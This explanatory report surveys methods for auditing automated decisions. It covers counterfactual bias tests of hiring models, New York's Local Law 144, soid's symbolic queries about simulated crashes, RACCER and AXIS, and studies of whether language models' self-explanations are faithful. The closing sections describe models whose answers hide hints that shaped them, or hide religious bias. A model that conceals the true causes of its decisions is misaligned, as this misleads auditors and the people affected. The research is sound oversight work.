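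Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system and trained simple stand-in models on public data. The main one used the Adult census records and treated an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next round. Its protected inputs were sex, race and being 40 or older. Of 14,653 test decisions, 8.0% changed when Barach neutralised these inputs, but only 0.90% changed from rejection to acceptance. In a second test on 1,584 records from COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, 2.7% of decisions changed, and nearly all of the people affected had been worse off because of their race.

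The Adult result is odd. If 8.0% of decisions changed and 0.90% went from rejection to acceptance, the other 7.1% went from acceptance to rejection. The system accepted only 12.8% of people, so more than half of those accepted would have been rejected if treated as members of the favoured group. This may be because Barach counts people aged 40 or older as disadvantaged. Older people tend to earn more, so in income data "under 40" is probably the less favourable value. An auditor should check which value raises the score before choosing a baseline.

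Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest Δ finds 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers select people by group. The method can do better than this, because an auditor who has both scores already knows which rejections would have become acceptances. Reviewing only those, 0.90% of all decisions, would find every harmed applicant. But the method defines "harmed" by its own test, so finding all of them wouldn't show that it finds all discrimination.

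A counterfactual test will miss discrimination through any proxy that isn't on its list. After Barach corrected every flagged decision in the Adult data, women's acceptance rate rose from 8% of men's to only 45%. Education and working hours, which Barach had classed as qualifications, differ between the sexes. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) gives graduation year, postcode and continuous employment as further examples of proxies in hiring. Illinois has prohibited the use of postcodes as proxies since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

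Language models make a complete list even harder to compile, because a CV is free text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open models in which the prose of CVs still revealed applicants' identity after identifying details had been removed.

### Whether a name can change on its own

Critics of paired tests object that nobody can change a name and keep everything else equal. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that names also suggest social class, which their design can't separate from race. A system that marks down "Lakisha" may be responding to class or to how rare the name is. The new name may also clash with other parts of the CV, such as a college or club that suggests a different background. As with the sex field on the loan form, other entries might have differed along with the name.

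Barach answers that the method measures how a system uses its inputs and makes no claim about causes in the wider world. If an application fails under one name and reliably succeeds under another, the name affected the decision, and an applicant can object to that without proving what the system associated with the name.

An auditor who wants to say that a system discriminates by race needs several names per group, chosen to vary in class, and other signals besides names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who compared different signals of the same group over 14.8 million prompts. The signals changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. An auditor should therefore report which signal the test used, and shouldn't treat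 a finding that names have no effect as a finding that race has no effect.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, but it doesn't require paired tests. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion need an independent audit every year and must tell candidates about the tool. Cen and Alur note that a violation can cost up to $1,500.

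The final rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires auditors to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, and divide it by the rate of the most selected category. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

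The system that judged Thomas and Julia would get a perfect ratio of 1.0, because it invited both of them twice. A system that ignored sex could get a low ratio if the men and women who applied had different qualifications. As in Amsterdam, though, comparing selection rates can reveal bias that works through a proxy, which a test that changes only names can't. An audit that used both methods would catch more than either alone. Local Law 144 also leaves out age.

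PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many employers don't record applicants' race and sex, which auditors need to compare selection rates. A paired test doesn't need these records because the auditor writes the applications. Another reason for low compliance, according to the article, is that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement.

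Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every audit published under the law by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but could find audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 at the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,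 NYC Promises Improvements*.

The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

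## A simulated car crash: questioning a program's code and traces

A paired test shows an auditor how a hiring system treats the applications in the test, but not how it would treat others. An auditor who has a program's source code can sometimes check every input in a stated range. Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid to do this and tried it on a simulated car crash.

In the simulation, a blue self-driving car reaches a junction. A red car has the right of way, but it is signalling a right turn, which would take it out of the blue car's path. The blue car drives on, but the red car goes straight instead of turning, and they collide.

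The blue car is at fault because it didn't have the right of way, but its operator's penalty may depend on why the car moved. Judson and colleagues cite the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". They trained three versions of the driving program, which share the same code and differ only in the model that chooses the next action. Each model learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program gains points for some outcomes and loses them for others.

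- The "standard" driver loses many points for a crash and gains some for speed. It may move without the right of way if that looks safe.
- The "impatient" driver gets 2,000 points for reaching its destination and loses none for a collision.
- The "pathological" driver gets 500 points for a collision and only 50 for arriving. It also gains points for waiting at an empty junction while other cars wait to enter, which can lure them into its path.

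In the logged situation, all three drivers enter the junction, so their behavior there doesn't distinguish them. A written explanation wouldn't either. Judson and colleagues point out that "it looked safe, and moving on brought the car closer to its goal" fits the standard driver and the pathological one equally well.

### Did, might and would

The tool accepts three kinds of question:

- A factual question asks what the program did. Did the blue car's program choose to move, or did the brakes fail?
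- A "might" question asks whether at least one case in a stated set leads to a given decision. Might the car have stayed still if the red car had signalled differently?
- A "would" question asks whether every case in the set leads to that decision. Would the car have moved whatever the red car had signalled?

The distinction between "might" and "would" comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The two are closely linked, because the car would always have moved if and only if there is no case in which it might have stayed still.

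Judson and colleagues planned to tell the drivers apart with two counterfactual questions. The first was whether a different turn signal could have kept the blue car still. The second was whether the blue car would have waited if it had arrived first and the red car had not been signalling a turn. A careful driver should react to the signal but has no reason to wait when it arrives first, so the expected answers are yes and no. An impatient driver goes in both situations, so both answers are no. A driver trying to cause a crash ignores the signal but waits so that it can hit the other car, so the answers are no and yes.

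### How the tool reaches an answer

Suppose a driving program has three instructions: if the other car signals right, go; otherwise, if the gap is more than 10 metres, go; otherwise, wait. An ordinary run with a right signal and a gap of 8 metres uses only the first instruction, so an auditor learns nothing about the other two from it.

Symbolic execution runs the program with unknowns in place of some or all of the inputs. At each branch it follows every option that is still possible and records the condition for getting there. For the invented program it would collect three paths:

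| Path | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal is right | Go |
| 2 | Signal is not right, gap is over 10 m | Go |
| 3 | Signal is not right, gap is 10 m or less | Wait |

The tool then passes these conditions to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If the auditor asks whether the car might wait with any signal and a gap between 12 and 20 metres, the solver finds a contradiction, because waiting requires a gap of 10 metres or less. This proves that the car would go in every such case, including those nobody has tested. If the range starts at 8 metres instead, the solver returns an example, such as a left signal and a gap of 9 metres. The auditor can run the car's program on that case to confirm it.

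In the crash, the log recorded the red car's signal as 2, and the possible values are 0, 1 and 2. The "might" question about the signal asks whether any values satisfy

*φ\** ∧ ¬*F* ∧ *Π* ∧ (move = 0)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Here *φ\** is the logged situation with the signal free to take any of its three values, *F* is the logged situation exactly as it happened, and *Π* is the set of path conditions with the decision each path leads to. In words, the query asks whether there is a situation that matches the log in everything but the signal, differs from what really happened, and makes the program stay still. The tool leaves out the real event so that it can't serve as the answer to a what-if question.

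The matching "would" question asks whether

(*φ\** ∧ ¬*F* ∧ *Π*) → (move = 1)

holds for all values, so that whenever the situation fits the description, the program moves.

Excluding the real event leaves only two signals, and an auditor could test both by running the program twice. The method is worth the effort when an input varies continuously. Judson and colleagues also let the red car's position on one axis range from 1.0 to 1.5. If the program stores positions as 64-bit floating-point numbers, that range contains about 2.25 quadrillion values, too many to try one by one.

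### Choosing the next question

The investigator begins with the log, which must contain the inputs as the program received them. She picks the critical moment, says which inputs may vary and by how much, and names a decision such as "stay still". The tool adds each answer to a list of established facts. If the answer to a "might" question is yes, or the answer to a "would" question is no, the tool also gives a concrete case, which may suggest what to ask next. The investigator decides when she knows enough. She can do all this with sliders and menus, without looking at the code.

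For the crash, she would first confirm that the program had chosen to move, then ask whether a different signal could have kept the car still. If so, the program fits the standard driver and she can stop. Otherwise, she goes on to the question about waiting.

Judson and colleagues put such queries to all three drivers:

| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Seconds | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
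| Did it move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.2 | 1 |
| With any signal, might it have stayed still? | Yes | No | No | 7.7–7.8 | 3 |
| With any signal and a position from 1.0 to 1.5, might it have stayed still? | Yes | No | Yes | 139–280 | 19 |

Each driver gives a different pattern of answers, so the queries distinguish between them. But the last query is looser than the planned question, which fixed the signal ("not signalling a turn") and asked whether the blue car *would* wait. The query allowed any signal and asked whether the car *might* stay still in at least one case.

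This explains why the answer for the standard driver was yes when Judson and colleagues had expected no. The range includes the red car's real position, 1.376, and the signal query had already shown that the standard driver might stay still there. The answer to the position query therefore had to be yes, so it added no information about that driver.

It is more informative about the other two. The impatient driver never stays still anywhere in the range, whatever the signal, which is a stronger result than was needed to answer the planned question. The pathological driver stays still in at least one case, and because the signal query ruled out the red car's real position, the red car must have been somewhere else in that case. The driver may have been luring the red car in or may have stayed still for some other reason. The solver must have produced a specific position and signal for this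 case, which would help to decide between these explanations, but Judson and colleagues don't report them.

For a closer query, an auditor would fix the signal at "no turn", restrict the red car to positions before the junction, and check whether the blue car would wait in every case. The auditor might also have to change which car has the right of way, since that can depend on which arrives first.

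The experiment was also easier than a real investigation because the researchers already knew there were three drivers and what each had been trained to do. An investigator after a real crash has no such list. A car that stops for a harmless reason not on the list could give the same answers as the pathological one. Judson and colleagues say only that a program's decisions can be consistent with a purpose, not that the program has intentions, and they leave the final judgment to the investigator.

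"Might" and "would" versions of the same query took about equally long, whatever the answer. Adding a third car, which stood outside the junction and didn't affect the decision, left the number of paths at three but doubled the time to about 16 seconds. The continuous range raised the number of paths to 19 and made the query take 20 to 30 times as long, with most of the extra time spent in symbolic execution rather than the solver. That was with one continuous input in a toy driving world, and real driving software has a great many.

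### Dividing the blame between systems

Judson and colleagues give a second example, which they don't report testing, of how such questions could be used to apportion blame. A pedestrian crosses against the lights while a truck hides her from a self-driving car. An automated traffic system at the junction misidentifies her as a cyclist and warns the car that a cyclist is crossing. The car's own sensors later identify her correctly, but too late for the car to stop.

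The investigator would ask four questions about two moments:

| Moment | Question | Traffic system largely to blame | Car alone to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning arrives | Did the warning make the car brake? | Yes | No |
| Warning arrives | Would a correct warning have made it brake, or brake harder? | Yes | No |
| Sensors see her | Did seeing her make it brake harder? | Yes | Yes |
| Sensors see her | Would it have braked less if its sensors had also reported a cyclist? | No | No |

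In the first pattern, the car responded to warnings and would have responded better to a correct one, so the error in the message made a difference. In the second, the car did not respond to the message, and correcting it would have changed nothing. An investigator who looked only at the braking record might blame the car in both cases.

### A fault outside the model

Judson and colleagues also tested a program that sorts people into high and low health risk. Its model was a decision tree with body mass index (BMI) as one input. The surrounding code calculates BMI by dividing weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres, but the values it received were in pounds and inches.

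The logged person weighed about 250 pounds. If she was 65 inches tall, a height chosen for illustration, her BMI was about 41.6. The program would have divided 250 by 65² and passed the tree a BMI of 0.06. The tree then rated her low risk, which would have been reasonable if a BMI of 0.06 were possible.

An auditor who tested only the tree would have found nothing wrong. The tool analyses the whole program, including the code that prepares the inputs. Judson and colleagues used the tool to check whether any weight would have led to a high-risk rating, and in about four seconds it found that at least one would.

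That answer alone doesn't reveal the error, because one would expect some weight to produce a high rating. The weight the solver returns is a better clue. If the tree's threshold is a BMI of 30, a person 65 inches tall would have to weigh more than 126,750 pounds to exceed it. Judson and colleagues don't give the weight their solver found, but an investigator who saw a figure like that would probably check the units.

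An auditor who receives a model file without the code around it could miss the same kind of fault. The Rotterdam reporters could run the welfare-fraud model on any record, but they couldn't tell from the file whether the city's software filled in records correctly.

### What the proofs take for granted

The answers are proofs about a particular program and log, so they apply to the crash only if the log is accurate and that program was driving the car. Judson and colleagues cite "defeat devices", software that behaves differently during a test, as a reason to check this separately.

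The tool also requires a deterministic program, one that always makes the same decision from the same inputs and internal state. An agent that draws its next word or action at random doesn't qualify unless the auditor can fix the random draws. Many self-driving systems use deep neural networks, which soid doesn't support. Judson and colleagues suggest adding existing solvers for such networks, but call this an open problem.

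The tool has another limitation, a deliberate one, in that it keeps everything outside the program fixed after the critical moment and so doesn't model how other drivers would react. It can prove that the blue car would have waited, but not that waiting would have prevented a crash. Judson and colleagues argue that a driver's purpose shows in what it tries to do, while the outcome also depends on everyone else. But an insurer or a victim may care more about whether the crash would still have happened.

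The investigator can also put the red car anywhere without explaining how it got there, as if she could "wave a magic wand". This keeps the questions simple, but she may describe a situation that couldn't arise, like the parent without children in the Rotterdam test. A solver will happily return such a case as an answer. (Only the investigator can rule it out, by narrowing the range.)

### Counterfactuals a policy could reach

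When a policy is too large for an auditor to prove how it will behave, the auditor can search for counterfactuals in a simulator instead. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) propose a method that considers only situations the policy could reach from the one in the log. Given a state and a decision the policy didn't make there, the method looks for a sequence of actions after which the policy would make that decision.

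Earlier methods chose the counterfactual state that looked most like the original. Gajcin and Dusparic object that two states can look alike and still be many steps apart. A chessboard with one pawn moved back a square looks almost the same as before, but no legal move leads there, because pawns can't go backwards. They therefore score each sequence of actions by

*L* = *α*·*R* + *β*·*F* + *γ*·*S*

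and choose the sequence with the lowest total. *R* is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *F* is one minus the probability that the policy would itself choose those actions. *S* is one minus the probability that the policy makes the desired decision at the end, given that chance may intervene on the way. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* say how much each part counts.

Suppose a car is following a slow van, and an auditor asks what would have led it to overtake. One sequence keeps the car behind the van for two more steps, until the oncoming lane is clear. Another swerves onto the verge, from where the car overtakes at once. With all weights set to 1 and a maximum of five actions, the scores might be:

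| Sequence | Length (*R*) | Unlikely under the policy (*F*) | Uncertain result (*S*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two steps | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Swerve onto the verge | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 1.10 |

The method would choose waiting, although swerving is shorter. An explanation based on the swerve would be true but misleading, because this policy hardly ever swerves.

The method builds a tree to find good sequences. It starts from the logged state, tries every available action, and scores the resulting states. It then extends the promising branches and occasionally tries neglected ones. Gajcin and Dusparic ran this search for 300 rounds and simulated each sequence ten times to estimate *S*. A sequence that works only 75% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about one time in 18, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a sequence is reliable.

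Unlike soid's solver, this search proves nothing about the states it didn't visit, so a sequence that leads the car to overtake may exist even if the search doesn't find it.

Gajcin and Dusparic call the method model-agnostic because it doesn't use the model's weights, but it still needs more than black-box access. It calculates *F* using the policy's estimate of how good each action is, which an operator's ordinary interface may not provide. It also needs the environment in which the policy acts, or a simulator of it.

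### From a grid to a bike-sharing scheme

The first version of the method covered only future changes that could still alter the decision, but an auditor investigating a crash usually needs to look back. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) includes a version called RACCER-Rewind, which returns to an earlier point in the trace and searches for different actions that would have led to another decision. It changes only the system's own actions, so an auditor asking about another driver's turn signal would still need something like soid, or a simulator that allows changes to other drivers.

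The researchers tested the methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, based on New York's. The policy sees 38 inputs, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather, and decides how many bikes to move from where to where. With up to ten bikes per transfer, it has roughly 250 possible actions. They chose the 100 of 306 states in which the difference between the best and the worst action was large.

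| Method | States explained | Seconds per explanation | Realistic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 99% | under 0.001 | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 99% | 191 | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance (looks forward) | 99% | 35 | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind (looks back) | 99% | 71 | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL, an older method, trains a neural network to turn one state into another in which the policy acts differently. It needed around 16 hours of training before it could produce any states, and 18% of those states broke a basic rule, such as by putting more bikes in a station than it could hold. The RACCER methods avoid these invalid states because they reach every state by running the simulator.

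The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the test counted any change in the policy's action as a success, so sending four bikes instead of five may have been enough. An auditor usually has a particular alternative in mind, such as sending the bikes to a different station, which is harder to find among 250 actions. Gajcin reports in her doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that RACCER had difficulty with the large number of actions in the bike-sharing task. But in her user study, which used a small grid game, people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals understood the policy's behaviour better than those who saw the older method's.

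To run the test, Gajcin and colleagues had to change the simulator so they could set it to any intermediate state. Training simulators often start only from the beginning. An auditor who wants to replay a decision from a log should ask early for the ability to set the simulator's state, because without it even a perfect log can't serve as a starting point.

### A language model as the investigator

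The soid investigator chooses each question herself. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, gave that job to a language model. Their system, AXIS, starts with a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" and a record of what happened. The language model can then send four commands to a driving simulator:

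- ADD puts another vehicle on the road.
- REMOVE takes one away.
- WHATIF makes a vehicle do something else from a given moment.
- WHAT asks what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

After each simulation the model reads a description of the result, writes a provisional explanation and chooses another command. It stops when it has enough information, or after ten rounds, and writes a final explanation.

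In the lane-change example, the model DeepSeek-R1 tried two counterfactuals, preventing vehicle 1's manoeuvre and removing vehicle 1. It reported that vehicle 0 had no need to change lanes in either case, and concluded that vehicle 0 had moved over to avoid vehicle 1.

The other vehicles in the simulator respond to changes, so AXIS can explore the consequences that soid leaves out. If vehicle 1 brakes instead of merging, the car behind it may brake too. The quality of the answer therefore depends on how accurately the simulator models human driving.

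Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Some scenarios included a hidden vehicle or a driver who behaved irrationally. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with one written by experts and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and its next action, choosing from four options each time:

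| Model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted, alone → with AXIS | Next action predicted, alone → with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

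Without any explanation, Claude correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. The explanations from AXIS therefore improved its goal predictions in four cases out of five, but for two models they made its next-action predictions less accurate.

The percentages fit a total of 22 questions per model, so the rise from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers. The gains in correctness are also uncertain because of how the researchers chose the explanations. AXIS wrote an explanation in every round, about five on average, and the table uses the one Claude rated highest for correctness and general quality. The language model on its own had only one attempt, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of several. Gyevnár and colleagues report that explanations from individual rounds could also beat the baseline, so selection probably doesn't explain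 all of the gain.

No people rated the explanations. Claude often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, though a human reader might not mind their absence. Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with human participants.

Most of the language models relied on REMOVE and WHATIF, which suit questions about causes, but smaller models with up to 7 billion parameters only copied text from their instructions. In later rounds, Llama sometimes dropped its earlier line of questioning, removed a vehicle it hadn't yet tested, and based its explanation on that result alone. An auditor who uses such a system should therefore keep every command and simulation result, and check the final explanation against them. The simulator's output shows what happened when vehicle 1 was removed, but the sentence about why vehicle 0 changed lanes is the language model's interpretation of that output.

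## Asking a language model what it would have decided

In AXIS, a language model explained how simulated cars behaved. An auditor can also ask a language model about its own decisions. If the bank's agent refuses a loan, the auditor can ask it "What would have had to be different for you to approve the loan?" and get an answer within seconds, without an optimiser, source code or a simulator. The answer is a self-explanation, a language model's account of why it answered as it did or what would have changed its answer.

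The model generates its explanation as it does any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches whatever produced the decision. But a counterfactual self-explanation is easy to check. If the explanation is that an income of €2,700 would have been enough, the auditor can submit the application with that income and see whether it is approved.

### Seven models and 1,600 houses

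In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven models. Each model had to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (from age and education), whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (from its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors), and whether a patient has heart disease (from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol). The test was whether the models could describe their own behaviour, so it didn't matter whether the predictions were right.

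Every input had a short list of permitted values, so there were only 1,600 possible houses and fewer than 2,000 possible people or patients. The researchers collected each model's answer for every case, which gave them its complete decision function and let them look up the nearest case with the opposite answer. They then asked the model to change each case so that it would have answered differently, and measured two things.

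Validity is the share of changed cases that really do get the other answer when the model sees them in a new conversation. (In the old one, its earlier answer might influence the new one.) Minimality is about whether the change was larger than it had to be:

distance = average over the inputs of | change | / (highest − lowest permitted value)

excess distance = distance to the suggested case − distance to the nearest case that gets the other answer

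An excess distance of 0 means no smaller change would have worked, and the maximum is 1. The researchers averaged the excess distance over the valid suggestions only.

They used two prompts. One simply asked for a change that would reverse the answer, and the other asked for the smallest such change and explained how to calculate the distance. The results for houses were:

| Model | Any change: validity | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: validity | Smallest change: excess distance |
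|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 0.35 | 13% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |

The models did somewhat better on the income task, which had only two inputs, but their average validity still fell from 97% to 36% when the prompt asked for the smallest change. Across all three tasks, the models given that prompt found the smallest change only 15% of the time.

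### One change too large and one too small

When OpenAI's o3 had to change a house's features so that it would value the house above $1.5 million, it suggested the largest house on the list in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This change always raised its valuation above the threshold. Suppose the original house had 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and that increasing its area to 5,000 square feet would have been enough. The necessary change has a distance of 0.05 and the suggested one 0.64, so the excess is 0.59. The suggestion would tell the owner little beyond the obvious fact that o3 values large houses more highly than small ones.

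DeepSeek-R1 70B erred in the other direction. It had put a house with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors above $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would bring it below, the model's written reasoning settled on 9,500 square feet and predicted that this would suffice. Mayne and colleagues don't report the result for that house. But the same model had also put a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors above $1.5 million. A bigger house with four more bedrooms would hardly be worth less, so the change almost certainly fails. (The final answer printed below the reasoning is a different, much smaller house. It is identical to the answer in another example, so it may be a copying error.)

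Validity and minimality trade off because the models seem able to identify which direction to change a case in, but not how far to change it. If a model's answer changes somewhere between 4,000 and 7,000 square feet and the model can't identify where, suggesting 10,000 will change the answer but reveal little about the cut-off, while suggesting 4,500 may well leave the answer unchanged. A model that could locate its cut-off would do well on both measures.

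The researchers considered two other explanations. The first was that the cut-off moved from run to run, so there was no definite answer to give. To check this, they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama, and 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. The second was that the models couldn't calculate distances. That may have held back the weaker ones, but o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

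A third explanation fits better. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and treated the question as one about house prices in general. Instructions to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that this may be because training rewards models for knowledge about the world rather than for predicting their own answers in other conversations.

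### Better results with text

All seven models are now at least a year old, and later work is more encouraging about some tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, also of older generations. Each model had to edit film reviews so that the model's own verdict would change from negative to positive or the reverse. With a simple prompt, the edits worked 3% of the time for the smallest Llama model, 82% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 94% for the largest Qwen model. In a second task, the models had to judge whether one statement follows from another, and size again made a large difference. The success rate of the edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

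The edits also stayed close to the original text, but the researchers couldn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked, because nobody can list every possible film review. The task may also require less self-knowledge. Anyone who knows English can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", but they would need to know about a particular model to say at what size it starts to call a house expensive.

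One variation should make auditors wary of explanations that merely look good. In it, the models first listed the decisive words and then changed only those. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the edits to reviews became smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but the share of edits that changed the model's verdict fell from 92% to 82%.

### Predicting other answers from the explanation

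Many self-explanations give a reason instead of a suggested change, so there is no altered case to submit. An auditor can still ask what the reason implies for other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation's counterfactual simulatability as how well someone who has read it can predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

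In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslims and pork is uncommon there. But it also answered that pork belly is not hard to find in Casablanca, although a reader of the first answer would expect the opposite.

Chen and colleagues measured how often readers correctly predicted a model's answers from its explanations, leaving out questions for which the explanation implied no answer. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right half the time, readers were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well readers could predict the model's answers from it.

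These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because readers might have predicted most answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study with the same lead author as the one on houses, therefore measured accuracy both ways:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in one or two characteristics, such as two heart patients of different ages. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%.

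This doesn't contradict the earlier study. An explanation that correctly names age as the reason for a diagnosis can help predict the answer for a much younger patient without revealing the age at which the diagnosis would change.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gains fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it came from reasoning that another model could supply.

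Some explanations misled the predictors. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who believed the stated principle would have concluded that sex did not affect the decision.

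One pair of answers can't settle that. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive, because explanations can vary between runs just as answers do. For Qwen3-32B, one of the 18 models, random variation would have limited even a perfect predictor to a gain of 78%. The model's explanations achieved a gain of 36%, so random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

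People may benefit less from a model's explanations than these software predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but an auditor's feeling of being better informed by an explanation still isn't evidence that the auditor can predict the model better.

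### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor who can read it might look there for the real causes of a decision. Researchers test whether the reasoning reveals those causes by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again and add, "A professor I know thinks it's B." If the model now answers B, the hint probably changed its answer, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

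The design of such a test affects what it can show. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) compares correct hints, incorrect hints and no hint. Incorrect hints give clearer evidence, because a model that switches to a wrong answer is less likely to have reached it on its own. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counts only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and has another language model judge whether the reasoning mentions the hint, because keyword searches can mislead.

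*Lie to Me* (2026) compares the reasoning with the answer that the user sees:

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

For the first three models, an auditor who saw only the answers would have missed nearly every hint. High figures for the reasoning are less reassuring than they look, because the reasoning can include a mention of a hint without a statement that the hint determined the answer.

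Influences that nobody planted can be harder to find in the reasoning, like the signals of race and sex that Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave the same model pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. In its reasoning about one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

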